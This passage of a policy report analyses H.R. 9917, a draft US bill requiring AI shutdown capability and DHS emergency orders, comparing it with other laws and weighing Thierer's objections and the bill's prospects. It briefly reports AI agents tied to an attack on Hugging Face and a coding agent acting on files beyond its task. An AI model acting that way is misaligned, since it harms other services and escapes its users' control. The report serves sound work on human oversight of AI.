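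| South Korea's Article 60 | Names agency heads; no procedure for verifying a request | None | None | None |
| NIST's MANAGE 2.4 | People must have assigned responsibilities | No specific test | None | None |
| California's S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Names developers and some cluster operators | No specific test of the shutdown | "Promptly", without a time limit | None |
| H.R. 9917 (draft) | Names the Secretary; no rule for verifying an order or on who in the company may act | Audit after an order; no test beforehand | "As soon as practicable"; companies can correct defects afterwards | Appeal, but no expiry date or conditions for restarting |

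Access control is weak in all the texts. They name people or bodies with authority, but a company also needs to know that an order is genuine. A forged DHS emergency order could take a major AI service offline, and the threat of a $20 million daily fine would discourage staff from taking time to check it.

The draft's rule on defects is the most troubling detail for reliability. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose off-switch fails during an emergency if it repairs the switch within that time. Because the draft requires no tests in advance, the company may not discover the defect until the emergency. DHS could close this gap by requiring regular tests in its rules, but the standards it would have to publish for shutting down AI systems would be voluntary.

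The laws also apply to only part of an agent. Perez found that no instrument in force covers the servers, the computing hardware or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. If DHS ordered the provider of the wholesaler's main model to stop inference, the queued payments would still go out. The wholesaler itself is far too small to be subject to such an order.

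The greatest omission is a procedure for lifting emergency orders. Perez proposes that every order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and specify the conditions for resuming operation and who may certify that the company has met them. Such an order would have spared Anthropic some of the uncertainty in June 2026. He also wants essential services such as hospitals and banks to be able to provide a defined minimum of service without AI, and equipment controlled by an AI agent to have a manual stop that anyone present can use.

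### The case for the bill and the objections

The supporters argue that nothing currently guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Perez's survey supports this for American AI law. Lieu's office adds that the government had to use an export law in June because it had no better one. The office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability, but voters may want this without wanting the government to decide when companies use it.

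The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, makes four objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*.

He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about emergency orders, which require a formal determination and consultation with two other officials. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had made it public. But the duty to have a shutdown capability would be useful, since a company can use that capability without waiting for an order.

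Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. This is a good objection to a rule that only requires a switch to exist. It would be weaker against a rule that sets a time limit and a maximum failure rate and requires tests, because companies that met it would have a working mechanism.

His third concern is that American companies would fall behind foreign ones, since American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Reason compares AI with commercial drones and blames years of approvals and paperwork for China's lead in that industry. The comparison is poor because the bill requires no approval before a release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, had already argued the opposite when the sponsors introduced it. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, and developers who can shut down their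 agents will win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, many companies would build good off-switches anyway, and the law would matter mainly for the rest. A shutdown order is a greater competitive risk than the duty to have a switch. When Fable 5 went offline, some of its customers moved to Chinese models.

Finally, Thierer warns that a government could abuse its power over a communications technology, and sees a conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010, but supporters dropped the idea, partly because of similar fears. The draft has some protection against abuse, including the report to Congress and the right to go to court. But an order takes effect before any court reviews it and has no end date, and information that companies give DHS is exempt from public disclosure. A government could therefore keep a model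 offline for a long time while the public knows little about why.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who uses the switch, what it turns off and when this is justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who decides, but the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, so two departments could give a company conflicting orders if Congress passed both. H.R. 9917 also lists what a company must be able to turn off, but not what happens to customers who depend on what is turned off.

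The text is weakest on when DHS may use its emergency power. A coding agent that tidies up files nobody asked it to touch is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so this harmless mistake might count as a covered incident, though the requirement of proportionate action should prevent a shutdown. But DHS would have no emergency power over a model that is likely to cause a disaster and hasn't yet done anything on the list of covered incidents. A trigger based on serious and imminent harm, as Perez proposes, would deal with both problems, but officials would then have to predict harm, which leaves more room for error and abuse.

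### The bill's prospects

By late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members take office in January, which would be unusually fast. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had passed a committee in July but none had reached the House floor.

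If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it lapses and Lieu has to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

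Lieu also has to settle a dispute about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties for AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu would accept a federal law only if it sets a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan has since proposed making the FRONTIER Act a similar minimum, but had not published the new text by late November.

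President Trump may be a greater obstacle. WLRN reports that in September he called it a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the Democrats would need Republican votes in both.
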